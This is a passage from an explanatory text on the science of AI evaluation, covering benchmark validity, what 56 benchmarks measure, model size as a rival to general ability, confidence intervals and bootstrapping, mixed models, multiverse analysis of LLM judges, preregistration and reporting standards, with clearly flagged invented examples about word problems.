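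The evaluator can check these conditions by predicting results on items that weren't used to build the theory. This is a weak test if the new items are nearly copies of the old ones, so a better test holds back a whole kind of item. For example, the evaluator might fit the formula to problems without division and then predict results on problems with division. The predictions also have to be more accurate than those of a simpler method. Demand scales passed a test like this by predicting success on unfamiliar tasks better than methods based on the questions' text did.

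Changing the items gives a sharper test because the evaluator controls what differs. According to the evaluator's formula, adding a fifth dependent step to a four-step problem should lower success from 83% to 69%. Changing Ana's name should not affect success. It is evidence against the theory if success stays the same when the step is added or changes when the name does. Testing the original and changed versions of the same problem makes the comparison more precise because any peculiarity of that problem affects both.

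Correlations between tests are useful evidence if the evaluator predicts the low ones as well as the high ones. *Convergent validity* means that measures of the same construct agree, and *discriminant validity* means that they agree less with measures of different constructs. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several constructs by several methods each, to separate agreement about the construct from agreement that comes from the method. Suppose an evaluator tests arithmetic and reading, each with multiple-choice questions and with written explanations that an LLM judge scores. If the two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.4 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.7, the format is affecting the scores more than the subject is. (These numbers are invented.)

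The theory also needs a rival. The formulas based on steps and on text length have made identical predictions so far, so only a case where they disagree can help. When rivals differ in complexity as well as fit, statisticians penalise the more complicated one, for example with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln(L)

Here d is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the highest probability it can assign to the data. A lower score is better, and adding a quantity lowers the score only if it raises ln(L) by more than 1.

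A good fit doesn't establish a theory, because theories that nobody tried may fit the results just as well, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost anything. Kearns fitted four statistical models to the same benchmark scores, and all four met the usual standards for acceptable fit, although they differed on whether a single ability dominates.

### What do 56 benchmarks measure?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied convergent and discriminant testing on an unusually large scale. They ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They labeled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, based on how its developers or earlier researchers had described it. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which a model's rank seemed to depend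 on how well it followed the answer format, leaving 48.

For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

They also compared answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two Rasch-type models, one with a single ability per AI system and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and used AUC to measure how well each model predicted them. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. A much higher AUC with separate abilities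 suggests that the two benchmarks measure different things.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

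Knowledge and reasoning were barely distinguishable. A single ability described a pair of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark about as well as it described two reasoning benchmarks. With summarization left out, rank correlations between capability benchmarks that shared a label were also no stronger, on average, than between those that didn't. Desai and colleagues limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens, which left most models no room to write out their reasoning. Longer answers might have distinguished reasoning from knowledge more clearly.

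Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks. Discriminant testing worked most clearly for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests generally did worse on over-refusal benchmarks (an average correlation of −0.42), as the developers of those benchmarks would expect.

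#### Does the format matter more than the concept?

Desai and colleagues found strong signs that the method of testing affects the rankings. If benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, scores from two tests of gender bias should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the correlation between scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher on average.

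They also tested what best predicted how strongly any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate. Scoring both with an LLM judge was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 0.53. Once they accounted for that, sharing a concept added nothing (−0.06). Replacing the default judge with another language model on four benchmarks left the result almost unchanged, so the quirks of that one judge don't explain it.

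The benchmarks with LLM judges may instead group together because all of them in this comparison measure refusal. Only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, doesn't use a judge, so the effect of using a judge is hard to separate from the effect of measuring refusal. That part of SG-Bench did group with other multiple-choice benchmarks, which supports the format explanation, but one benchmark is weak evidence. A better test would include reasoning benchmarks with LLM judges and more refusal benchmarks without them.

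#### When a benchmark has the wrong label

BBQ, the social-bias test that Ai2's BenchMIRT linked to general reasoning, also looked mislabelled in Desai and colleagues' analysis. Ignoring signs, BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. This is a practical concern because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release results they examined for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

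Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, also correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, by a similar margin. Models have to predict people's incomes and lose points for differences between groups, so a model with more knowledge of real inequality can look less fair. This finding is a little less secure than the one about BBQ because Desai and colleagues noticed the link in their own table of correlations and then tested it on the same scores, whereas earlier research had suggested the BBQ hypothesis.

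#### How far the results reach

When Desai and colleagues analysed older and newer models separately, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth had the same direction but was less certain with half as many models. The newer models are still mostly small or mid-sized, so the results may not apply to today's strongest models.

Desai and colleagues give two main reasons for caution about what the correlations mean. First, a single general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks, which would make knowledge and reasoning look alike even if they are distinct. They suggest removing the largest shared dimension from the scores and seeing what remains. Second, some concepts work like a composite index, whose parts needn't correlate. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs of health. Two safety benchmarks may likewise disagree because each measures a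 different part of safety well. Since developers often define their concepts vaguely, low agreement alone can't show whether the benchmarks measure a concept badly or their developers define it differently.

### Is general ability just model size?

A general dimension in AI scores may come from differences in model size, a source that human testing lacks. Language models differ enormously in their number of *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, and models with more parameters tend to do better at most tasks. *Factor models* use a few hidden abilities to explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. They contain no term for size, so the effect of size can appear as an ability. Kearns suspects that this happened in the analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who reported a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in their leaderboard scores.

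*Scaling laws* are equations that predict a model's performance from its size. Kearns examines a version that first uses principal component analysis to condense benchmark scores into a few numbers. This method does not account for measurement error, so the effects of a confusing prompt or an awkward answer format become part of the estimated capability.

Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches:

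capability = w × log(size) + a remainder specific to the AI model

adjusted score = loadings × capabilities + error

The weight w measures how strongly size affects a capability, and the loadings measure how strongly each capability affects performance on each task. The adjustment to the scores accounts for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and success.

Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. Adding size lowered the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743, a clear improvement, but the version with size did slightly worse on measures of absolute fit.

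Kearns also tested prediction. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the weaker 80% of results to learn how those capabilities related to the task, and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the scaling-law version and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model's advantage over the scaling-law version was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). It had lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and one task, about sequences of events, accounts for roughly 70% of the gap between the two averages.

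The results give only partial support to the idea that apparent general ability reflects model size. The largest factor explained 72% of the shared variation in the ordinary factor model and 41% in the structured model. But a factor model with the S-shaped curve and no term for size gave almost the same split as the structured model, so the drop seems to come from the curve rather than from size. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the pattern must therefore come from something else the models share, such as similar training data or a real general ability.

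The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591 to remove redundant models. Kearns also points out that the analysis can't establish causes and that every question was multiple choice. Still, the work shows that anyone who infers an ability from correlated scores should test model size as a rival explanation.

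### A failed prediction in the invented evaluation

The evaluator of the word problems can run an experiment instead of relying on correlations. They take 100 four-step problems and add irrelevant sentences to each, such as a remark that Ana's brother has a red bicycle. The number of dependent steps stays at four, so the formula still predicts 83% success. The system solves 55%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 65%. (These numbers are invented.)

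If the true rate were 83% and the answers were independent, a result this low would occur less than once in a billion tests. This rules out chance as the explanation, so at least one assumption behind the prediction is false. The most obvious candidate is the central claim that success depends only on the number of dependent steps, but the evaluator has to check the prediction's several auxiliary assumptions before rejecting the theory.

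| Auxiliary assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The formula's 6 and 0.8 are right for this system. | Run the same 100 problems without the added sentences. If the system again solves about 55%, the sentences aren't the cause. |
| The added sentences really are irrelevant. | Have two people solve the new versions without the answer key. A remark that Ana's brother borrowed a pencil would change the answer. |
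| The system had room to finish. | Count the answers that ran into the token limit. |
| The parser still reads the answers correctly. | Mark the failed answers by hand. |

A prediction always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben thinks that AI researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a reasonable starting point, but an evaluator who always finds another fault in the test can never reject a hypothesis. Evaluators can avoid this by listing their checks on the test in advance and accepting the result if those checks find no fault.

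Suppose the system solves about 83% of the original problems and the other checks find nothing. The evaluator then has to reject the claim that only dependent steps make a word problem harder. Chain length might still determine success on problems without irrelevant details, which the specification excluded from the start. But everyday problems are full of irrelevant details, so under this narrower claim the score would no longer be strong evidence of how well the system solves them.

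The result could fit the rival theory that long texts cause the failures. If the added sentences made the four-step problems as long as six-step ones, the length formula would predict 50%, which is inside the interval. But the system might instead cope with long texts and have trouble deciding which facts matter. To distinguish between these explanations, the evaluator could state the same relevant facts in more words, without adding anything irrelevant.

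### Why a rewritten theory needs new data

It would be easy to repair the theory on the spot. The evaluator could propose that the irrelevant sentences add as much difficulty as 1.75 extra steps:

σ(0.8(6 − 4 − 1.75)) = σ(0.2) ≈ 55%

Or they could propose that the sentences throw the system off about a third of the time, however long the chain is:

0.83 × 0.66 ≈ 55%

Both repairs match the result perfectly, but only because the evaluator chose the 1.75 and the 0.66 to make them match. The 55% was evidence against the old theory because the evaluator had predicted a different result. It can't be evidence for either new theory, and running the same 100 problems again wouldn't help.

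The two repairs predict different results on problems that the evaluator hasn't tried yet. On two-step problems with the same kind of added sentences, the extra-steps version predicts 86% success and the distraction version predicts 63%. The evaluator writes down both figures, then has new problems written and checked, and runs 100 of them. With 100 problems, a result near either figure would count clearly against the other version, and a result of 75% would count against both.

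## How should results and their dependence on modelling choices be reported?

In the main test of the word problems, which had 100 problems with 20 versions of each, one system answered 70% of the 2,000 versions correctly. (All numbers about the word problems are invented.) Readers can do little with the 70% unless they also know what it estimates, how far off it might be, and whether another reasonable analysis would have led to a different conclusion.

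### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The 70% could estimate how well the system does on these 100 problems, or how well it would do on every problem that fits the specification. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates these two estimands. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

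The best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be 70%, but their uncertainty differs. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A repeated study of benchmark accuracy would use the same 100 problems, so the result would vary only with the wording and the randomness of the system's answers. A repeated study of generalized accuracy would use 100 new problems, which might be easier or harder.

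A common mistake is to treat all 2,000 answers as independent. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

This is wrong for both estimands. A system tends to solve most versions of an easy problem and few versions of a hard one, so 20 answers to one problem carry much less information about the wider population than answers to 20 different problems.

Suppose the success rates of the 100 problems have a standard deviation of 0.35. The total variance of the answers, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, then splits into about 0.118 between problems and 0.092 within them. (The square of 0.35 is 0.1225, slightly more than 0.118, because each problem's success rate comes from only 20 answers.) The correct margins are

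benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(0.092 / 2,000) ≈ 1.3 points

generalized accuracy: 1.96 × 0.35 / √100 ≈ 6.9 points

The evaluator can therefore be fairly precise about these 100 problems but much less precise about problems of this kind in general. Collecting more answers doesn't necessarily help, as the table shows for the same system under different designs.

| Problems | Versions of each | Answers | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
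|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±5.9 | ±9.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±1.3 | ±6.9 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | ±0.4 | ±6.7 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | ±1.3 | ±3.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.3 | ±2.0 |

The ±2.0 would have been right for generalized accuracy if the evaluator had asked 2,000 different problems once each. But writing and checking 2,000 problems is a lot of work, and with only one version of each, the evaluator couldn't tell how much the wording matters. As a compromise, Jo and Wilson suggest that evaluators on a budget use at least three phrasings of each question and as many questions as they can then afford.

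All of these margins are valid only if the problems are a random sample of the population. If the evaluator chose problems that were easy to write, and those are also easy to solve, the 70% is too high, and none of the margins in the table include that error.

### The clustered bootstrap

The formulas above work for a simple average. For more complicated results, such as the chain length at which a system starts to fail, evaluators often simulate the repeated studies instead. Jo and Wilson use a *clustered bootstrap*, which for the word problems goes like this:

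1. Draw 100 problems at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some problems will come up several times, and about 37 won't come up at all.
2. Average the 20 answers to each problem drawn, then average those 100 results.
3. Do this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The method is called "clustered" because it always keeps the 20 answers to a problem together. This gives about ±6.9 without assuming how similar the answers to one problem are. Drawing individual answers instead would give the misleading ±2.0 again.

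The simulation has to match how the evaluator collected the problems. If 10 people each wrote 10 problems and each person has a distinct style, the evaluator should draw writers at random and include all 10 problems from each writer drawn. If the evaluator fixed the number of problems at each chain length in advance, they should draw separately within each length, which will usually give a narrower interval. For benchmark accuracy, they should keep all 100 problems every time and redraw only the answers.

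When two systems attempt the same problems, evaluators need to compare their results problem by problem. Suppose a second system solves 64%, 6 points less than the first, with a similar margin. The two intervals overlap heavily. If the systems had attempted different problems, the margin for the gap would be about ±9.7 points. But problems that are hard for one system are often hard for the other. If the differences between their success rates have a standard deviation of 0.20 across the problems, the margin for the gap is only ±3.9 points, and the evaluator can conclude that the first system is better at problems of this kind. Bean and colleagues include statistical comparison of models among their eight recommendations.

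### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues mainly propose analysing benchmarks with *generalized linear mixed models*. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is a hierarchical Rasch model, in which the analyst treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from one distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates its spread. Generalized accuracy is then the system's average chance of success over the whole distribution, including difficulties that no benchmark question has.

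This approach requires extra assumptions. If half the questions are trivial and half are nearly impossible, a single bell curve describes their difficulty badly, and the interval may be misleadingly narrow. The simple version also assumes that each question is equally difficult for every system of the same ability. An analyst can check some of these assumptions, for example by plotting the estimated difficulties.

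Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the different methods gave similar accuracies on GPQA-Diamond but intervals of different widths.

| Estimand | Widths of the intervals on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
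| Benchmark accuracy | The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave much wider intervals than a valid method. |
| Generalized accuracy | The usual formula gave the widest intervals, averaging repeated runs of each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. |

The usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy, so an evaluator who uses it there loses only some precision. The choice of estimand can matter more than the choice of method. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the claim that one "beats" the other could be true for the questions in GPQA-Diamond but unproven for graduate-level science questions in general.

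A mixed model also estimates the difficulty of each question. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers had labelled each question as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level, but the typical estimated difficulty was nearly the same for all three labels. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't use those labels to claim that a model is good at undergraduate science and weak at expert science.

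Separating the variance between questions from the variance between repeated attempts at the same question can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, and their success varied more from one question to another. A user who gets a wrong answer about a table should therefore expect less benefit from asking again than one who gets a wrong answer about a fallacy.

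### The same answers under four theories

Confidence intervals are calculated within a measurement model, so they leave out uncertainty about the model itself. Jo and Wilson demonstrate the problem with their test of seven small open models on eight tasks. They analysed the answers in four ways, using classical test theory, item response theory, a cognitive diagnostic model and a Bayesian network of skills.

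Accuracy and the ability scores from item response theory ranked the models similarly, but the ability scores sometimes separated models with similar accuracies because they gave more credit for success on hard questions. Item response theory also needed fewer questions, since a program could choose the most informative question to ask next. Choosing questions this way requires first estimating each question's difficulty and discrimination from other models' full results.

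Equal accuracy could still mean unequal ability, as with the Qwen model that got a lower ability estimate on the easier sarcasm questions. Jo and Wilson fixed the scale by assuming that abilities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the estimates are relative to the seven models in the analysis. Anyone who publishes an ability estimate needs to name the comparison group, because the same model could get a lower estimate when compared with stronger models.

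The two theories with several skills gave different estimates of social reasoning. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only poor social reasoning could explain poor results on film recommendations. Jo and Wilson gave the Bayesian network an additional skill, world knowledge, which also affected the film and causal-judgement tasks. The network attributed many errors on those tasks to a lack of knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

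For example, a model might score 80% on sarcasm and 40% on films. If both tasks depend only on social reasoning, the estimate of that skill has to fall between the two scores. If films also require knowledge, and success requires both skills, the scores fit 80% on social reasoning and 50% on knowledge, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which account is right, but could find out more by supplying the relevant facts about each film and checking whether the 40% rises towards 80%.

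The experiment is best read as a demonstration of method. Seven related models are far too few to reliably estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, Jo and Wilson chose the diagram of skills themselves, and nobody knows the models' true level of social reasoning. But the experiment shows that the conclusion that a model has good social reasoning can depend on whether the analyst added another skill to the diagram, so a report of such a result should include the diagram.

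### Multiverse analysis

An evaluator can examine this dependence by repeating the analysis with other choices, as METR did for its time horizons. A *multiverse analysis* repeats the analysis for every defensible combination of choices and reports the spread of results. The method comes from fields where analysts had reached different conclusions from the same data. In one case, 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans and their findings differed.

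Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, applies the idea to an LLM judge, though without using the term. The benchmark is Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompts. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both models' answers fixed, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. The models were GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Yorke varied three parts of the judge's instructions:

- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own, which include helpfulness and concision, or a set that put accuracy first.
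- The judge either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict.
- The judge either got no description of the task or heard that it was a coding task.

These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 setups. Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice, all on one day with the same version of GPT-4.1. He set the temperature to zero to minimise randomness. Judges can be biased towards whichever answer comes first, so each run included both orders.

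In the table, a score above 50 favours GPT-4.1 mini. The next column is the share of prompts whose outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) differed from the default setup. Some outcomes change even when the instructions don't, so the last column subtracts the average disagreement between unchanged runs of the two setups.

| Judge's instructions | Average score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Excess over unchanged reruns |
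|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | 21.2% (between its own runs) | – |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 28.2% | 7.9 points |
| Verdict only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Verdict only, coding description | 49.9 | 37.7% | 23.6 points |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 35.0 points |
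| All three changes | 49.7 | 44.3% | 32.0 points |

Rerunning the default setup changed about a fifth of the outcomes but moved the score by only about a point, because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

Most of the instability occurred when the two answers were close in quality. When the default judge had rated them as equal, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one. The verdict-only setups differed mainly because they produced many more ties. With Arena-Hard's own criteria, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts when the judge gave no reasons.

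One programming prompt shows why individual verdicts matter. It included three worked examples, so Yorke could test both answers by running them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. But in a May run, the default judge recorded a decisive win for GPT-4.1 mini. Several other setups preferred o3-mini's program, and the default judge reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the run in August.

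Yorke has no correct verdicts to compare with for nearly all the prompts, so the study measures how much the results vary and can't identify the best setup. Yorke also chose two models that performed almost equally well, which makes the outcome more likely to change than if one were much stronger. The verdict-only version of Arena-Hard's criteria also dropped several other instructions, including one to write a reference answer first, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the effect.

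#### Which alternatives are defensible?

A good test for including an alternative analysis in a multiverse is whether the evaluator would have accepted it as the main analysis before seeing any results. This rules out known errors, such as treating the 2,000 answers to the word problems as independent. Including the resulting ±2.0 would only make the results look more certain than they are.

Yorke's coding description passes the test for the 253 coding prompts, which it describes correctly, but fails it for the 247 mathematics prompts, because no careful evaluator would tell a judge that a mathematics problem is a coding task. The description's effect was 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts. On the coding prompts, it was 2.2 points (with an interval from −0.4 to 5.0), which is too small to distinguish from an unchanged rerun.

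The alternatives should also answer the same question. Generalized and benchmark accuracy are different estimands, so the evaluator should report them separately rather than as two ends of one range. Accuracy and item response ability are on different scales, but the evaluator can still check whether both support the same conclusion, for example that one system is better than another.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Five choices with three options each give 243 analyses. Reanalysing stored answers takes little compute, so an evaluator can often run every combination. New runs take more compute. Yorke's 17 runs, for example, required 17,000 calls to the judge. When the budget is limited, it makes sense to vary the choices that experts dispute or that changed results in earlier studies.

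#### Reporting the spread honestly

Selective reporting can make ordinary variation look like a result. Yorke compared the three default runs with Arena-Hard's published judgements of 27 other models, using the benchmark's own scoring method. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. A company that ran the judge three times and published only the best run would gain four places without changing the model, the prompts or the instructions.

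Evaluators can prevent this by listing their analyses beforehand and reporting every one, including those that went wrong. For example, Yorke reports that a trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge stopped after 129 prompts because it exceeded its cost and rate limits.

A list of 243 numbers is hardly more useful to readers than a single number, so it helps to state each conclusion in words and sort it into one of three groups. A conclusion *survives* if every defensible analysis supports it, *weakens* if some make the effect uncertain or too small to matter, and *reverses* if some support the opposite conclusion.

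In Yorke's study, the conclusion that the two models are close still holds, because all eight average scores are within four points of 50. The evidence that GPT-4.1 mini is better is weaker, because its lead disappears in all four verdict-only setups. The conclusion that GPT-4.1 mini gave the better answer to the programming problem reverses.

Identifying which choice changed the result also helps. Yorke tested every combination, so readers can compare pairs of setups that differ in only one respect. On average, asking for the verdict alone lowered the score by 3.7 points, while the new criteria and the coding description each changed it by less than half a point. Someone choosing a judge can therefore concentrate on whether it should reason before giving a verdict.

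The share of analyses that support a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. GPT-4.1 mini led in four of the eight setups, but adding another variation of the verdict-only instructions would have made that four of nine without new evidence about the models.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The surest way to show that a choice didn't depend on the results is to make it before there are any. In *preregistration*, researchers record their plan before they collect data. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, the UK and the US, treats preregistration as good practice. It recommends reviewing and approving even the draft report of the results before testers start setting up the model.

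In the plan for the word problems, the evaluator would name the estimand and the main analysis, set the rule for unfinished answers, list the alternative analyses, and state the smallest gap between two systems that they would consider important. If they later find an error in the answer key, they should correct it, report the result with and without the correction, and mark the change as a departure from the plan.

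Evaluators who adjust the prompt or settings to improve a model's performance need separate data for tuning and for the final result. The International Network suggests using a handful of questions for early exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. It calls reusing the tuning questions for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

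Separating the data makes the final result of a small test less precise. If the evaluator of the word problems kept only 25 of the 100 problems for the final result, the margin for generalized accuracy would grow from ±6.9 to ±13.7. The International Network says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. The evaluator avoids separating the data by choosing one short instruction in advance and tuning nothing, but this risks underestimating systems that would have done better with another prompt.

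### An Evaluation Card for the word problems

Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card is a short template for the assumptions behind a score. It has four fields.

Under *Meaning of capability*, the report should state what a higher score means, specifically enough to limit the claim. For example, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

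*Task or domain structure* covers whether the tasks draw on one ability, several skills or no common structure. It should include the diagram that determines how much social reasoning a model appears to have.

*Sources of systematic variation* is for which conditions the evaluator averaged over and which they held constant.

The evaluator should use *Robustness checks* to report whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. Where they don't, the evaluator should describe the disagreement and suggest an explanation.

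The evaluator of the word problems fills in the card as follows. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | A higher score means that a system can carry out a longer chain of dependent steps before it fails more often than it succeeds. The claim covers short problems without irrelevant details. In a separate experiment, adding such details to four-step problems lowered success to 55%, when the theory had predicted 83%. |
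| Task or domain structure | The Rasch model, with one ability. Difficulty rises with the number of dependent steps. One-step problems check reading and calculation separately. The test has not yet separated the effect of more steps from the effect of longer texts. |
| Sources of systematic variation | Averaged over: 20 wordings of each problem. Held constant: no tools, one short instruction, each provider's default settings and one token limit. Varied separately: half and double the token limit. Not covered: long conversations, other languages, and systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. |
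| Robustness checks | Accuracy is 70%, with a margin of ±1.3 points for these problems and ±6.9 for problems of this kind. The evaluator repeats each comparison between systems with plain accuracy, with unequal discriminations, and with unfinished answers left out, and reports any conclusion that changes. |

The entry on meaning includes a failed prediction that many developers would be tempted to leave out. Without it, a reader might assume that the score applies to everyday problems. The card also includes a reason not to rely much on the 70% figure, which depends on the mix of chain lengths in the test. With more eight-step problems, the same system would have scored lower, but the chain length at which it begins to fail should stay about the same.

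None of the template's fields covers item quality or scoring accuracy, so an evaluator could complete the card perfectly for a benchmark full of wrong answer keys. Evaluators also need to report their item checks and the error rates of any judge alongside the card.

### Other reporting standards

A separate project with almost the same name, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that automatically collects published results and combines them with information about the benchmark and the model. The researchers based it on a review of 52 papers and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Their framework follows an evaluation through five stages: design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication.

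The system records each score with a full path showing where it comes from. For example, it records "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" under the MATH family of benchmarks, then the organisation's collection, the MATH-500 test, its advanced section and the accuracy metric. It also adds four signals, one each for reproducibility, completeness of the documentation, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other results.

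Reuel and colleagues applied this to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of the missing settings may exist in places the software didn't search, but this is unlikely to fully explain gaps this large.

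Reuel and colleagues can process thousands of results for their cards because nobody has to fill in a form, and they point out that developers have not widely adopted form-based documentation. But software can't extract a theory that the developers never wrote down. Jo and Wilson's card requires the evaluator to write one down, so the card will help only where evaluators are willing to do that work.

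Government guidance focuses more on sound procedure. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on March 31, and the international guide published in July still links to the draft. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST has meanwhile published drafts for other kinds of assessment. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for building tests around an organisation's own goals, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22.

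*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an international network's first best-practice guide, which is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Under the guide, evaluators should define what they are measuring, report uncertainty, and record the model version, the provider and all the settings. It does not cover building new evaluations or interpreting results, so an evaluator could follow it carefully and still draw an unjustified conclusion from sound numbers.

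| Document | Main subject | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card | The theory behind a score | Quality of items and scoring | Proposed in a conference paper |
| Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards | How a score came about and who reported it | Anything that developers haven't published | Working system |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Other kinds of evaluation | Draft |
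| International Network's guide | Choosing and running existing benchmarks | Building evaluations and interpreting results | Published in July 2026 |

Whichever template evaluators use, they can make a report far more useful by publishing a table of the scores for every item and attempt. Readers can then fit a different theory to the scores or recalculate an interval they doubt. The evaluator of the word problems can keep the problems private for the next test by listing only an ID, the number of steps and the word count for each one. Readers can still check whether success falls with the number of steps or with the word count.

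## Is an explicit theory needed when a benchmark only ranks or predicts?

The evaluator of the word problems has now written a specification, collected 20 wordings of each problem and had two people solve everything without the answer key. A manager who only wants to know which of two systems to buy could fairly ask why this work was necessary. Many machine learning researchers would sympathise, because they see a benchmark as an engineering tool that only has to be cheap, standard and good at ranking systems.

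### The case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the fullest defence of this view. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks and then asks why they have worked anyway. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls today's benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

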